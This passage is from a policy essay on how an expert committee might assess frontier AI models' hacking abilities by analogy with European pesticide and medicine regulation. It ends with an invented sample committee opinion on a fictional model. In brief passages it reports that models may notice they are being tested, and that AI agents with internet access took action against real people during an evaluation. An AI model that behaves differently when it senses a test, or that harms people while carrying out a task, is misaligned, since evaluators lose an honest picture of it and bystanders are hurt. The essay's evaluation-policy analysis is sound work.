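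The premise therefore holds for hacking, but only for a few months at a time. A committee should agree on a way to replace tests quickly, because a fixed list would soon be useless. Such agreement can be slow to reach, as it was with EFSA's guidance on bees, which governments argued over for a decade. Experts agree much less on how to test whether a model would act against its users.

Assessors cannot observe a catastrophe in a test, so they look for warning signs, much as EFSA relied on a change in the immune cells of mice rather than on a disease. For hacking, the inference from test results to real harm is fairly direct, because a realistic simulated network resembles a real one more than a mouse resembles a person.

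A model's failure on a capability test is harder to interpret than its success. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time. Models may also notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its behavioural tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A committee could therefore conclude with some confidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but would need far more evidence to conclude that it lacks one.

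Testing can also cause harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents with internet access took action against real people during an evaluation. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls, and resumed most of its work by October. A committee that orders tests would need similar controls, and time to set them up.

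An AI model can change while it is being assessed. The last full review of glyphosate took nearly four years, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later. AISI spent four days testing the newer model before its release, finishing on 13 November, and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI had meanwhile tightened the safeguards, so the public received a different version from the one AISI had tested.

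Assessors can partly deal with changes to an AI system by assessing the model separately from its safeguards, roughly as ECHA assesses a pesticide's hazard and EFSA its risk. A model's ability changes when the developer trains it further or gives it better tools, while safeguards can change in a day. One opinion could cover the ability of a named version, and a much quicker check could cover the safeguards each time they change. For a slightly altered model, assessors might extrapolate from the version they tested. EFSA's panel did this with untested maize combinations, and Wal's dissent was about that step.

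Many more independent experts can judge whether a network is well defended than can test the strongest AI models. Most people who have tested those models needed the developer's permission, while judging a network's defences takes ordinary security expertise, which does not depend on AI companies. SpecterOps and the NCSC provided that expertise for Zero Energy, and curl's maintainers could judge the model's reports because they knew their own code.

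Experts' independence still needs checking. Several of the companies whose favourable accounts Epoch AI cited had received Mythos Preview through Glasswing, and some of them sell protection against hackers. EFSA would treat these ties as interests to declare, and some would probably disqualify a panel member. Independent assessment seems feasible for hacking as long as the developer supplies the model and the committee chooses the testers. It is less certain for questions about how training shapes a model, which few people outside the companies have been able to study closely.

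The premise that an authority can refuse approval is the weakest. OpenAI commissioned tests of GPT-6 Astra, rated the hazard, decided that its protections were good enough and released the model. The European system divides those jobs among the applicant, the agency and the Commission.

The separation does not always require approval before sale. The Commission restricted neonicotinoids years after they reached the market, and it can order a developer to withdraw an AI model from the EU as a last resort. But withdrawal works only while the developer controls every copy. In November the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegal resellers of access. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so any refusal of an open model has to come before its release.

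*Safe before sale*, a 2023 report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes such a power. It draws lessons for AI from the US Food and Drug Administration, including approval at set stages and a burden of proof on developers. The FDA both assesses the evidence and decides on approval, so the proposal borrows the approval stage without the European separation of those roles.

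The most serious argument against refusal is that defenders need these models too. Kapoor and colleagues think society should put much more effort into resilience, and the record number of security fixes suggests that access to strong models helps. But an authority can also allow limited access. Under Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, and CHMP recommended lecanemab only for certain patients with controlled access. A public authority could impose similar conditions and, unlike a company, would have to explain them.

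### A one-page opinion on an invented model

Suppose a company called Northlight plans to release an AI system, Tern 2, and the authority asks a committee whether the model has a catastrophic hacking ability. The opinion below uses EFSA's probability scale. All the details are invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Could Tern 2 (version of 4 May), with its safeguards off, no human help and $1,000 per attempt, take control of most of ten company networks that meet a published security standard, while a professional security team is on duty? |
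| Evidence | On three simulated networks without a security team, Tern 2 succeeded in 12 of 12, 9 of 12 and 8 of 12 runs. Its predecessor succeeded in 1 of 36. |
| Majority (7 members) | Likely (66–90%). In most runs, the model finished faster than security teams usually respond. |
| Minority (2 members) | Unlikely (10–33%). The model left obvious traces, and an alert team would have noticed them early. |
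| Reply to the minority | The majority accepts that the traces were obvious but doubts that teams would act on them within an hour. The minority confirms that this describes its view fairly. |
| Declared interests | A tenth expert, whose employer tests models for Northlight, answered questions and then left. One member signed a public letter calling for slower AI development, and voted. |
| Data gaps | No test included a security team. One firm designed all three networks. Northlight supplied a summary of its own tests, not every run. |
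| Reopening | Any further training or major new tools; a test with a security team; a serious incident involving Tern 2; otherwise after six months. |
| Not decided here | Whether the authority should allow the release, and with what safeguards. |

The majority and minority reach different probabilities of success only because they disagree about whether the model can usually finish before the defenders react. All nine members give it a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if it can, and a 5 per cent chance if it cannot. The majority puts the chance that it can at 80 per cent and the minority at 20 per cent.

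Majority: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

Minority: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

The average for all nine members would be about 62 per cent, or "about as likely as not" on EFSA's scale, but no member holds that view. The average would also hide that one experiment, a run with a security team on duty, could lead the two groups to agree.

Whether that experiment is worth a delay depends on the authority's threshold for requiring extra safeguards. If it had decided in advance to require them above a 20 per cent probability, it could act at once, because both groups' central estimates are above that level, although the minority's range extends below it. If the threshold were 50 per cent, the two groups' estimates would lead to opposite decisions, and a few weeks of testing could be well worthwhile. AISI's four days of testing in November suggest that the runs themselves need not take long once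 the network exists.

A developer might quote the minority view to make the danger look doubtful, so the committee would answer that view on the same page of its opinion. Attackers might learn something from the evidence, so the committee would describe the tests in general terms and give the authority the details in a confidential annex.

The narrow question leaves out people with modest skills who use Tern 2 as an assistant. That may be the more common danger, since the attacks the NCSC reported in November relied on known weaknesses. The committee would need a separate page for that case, with its own tests and quite possibly a different majority.
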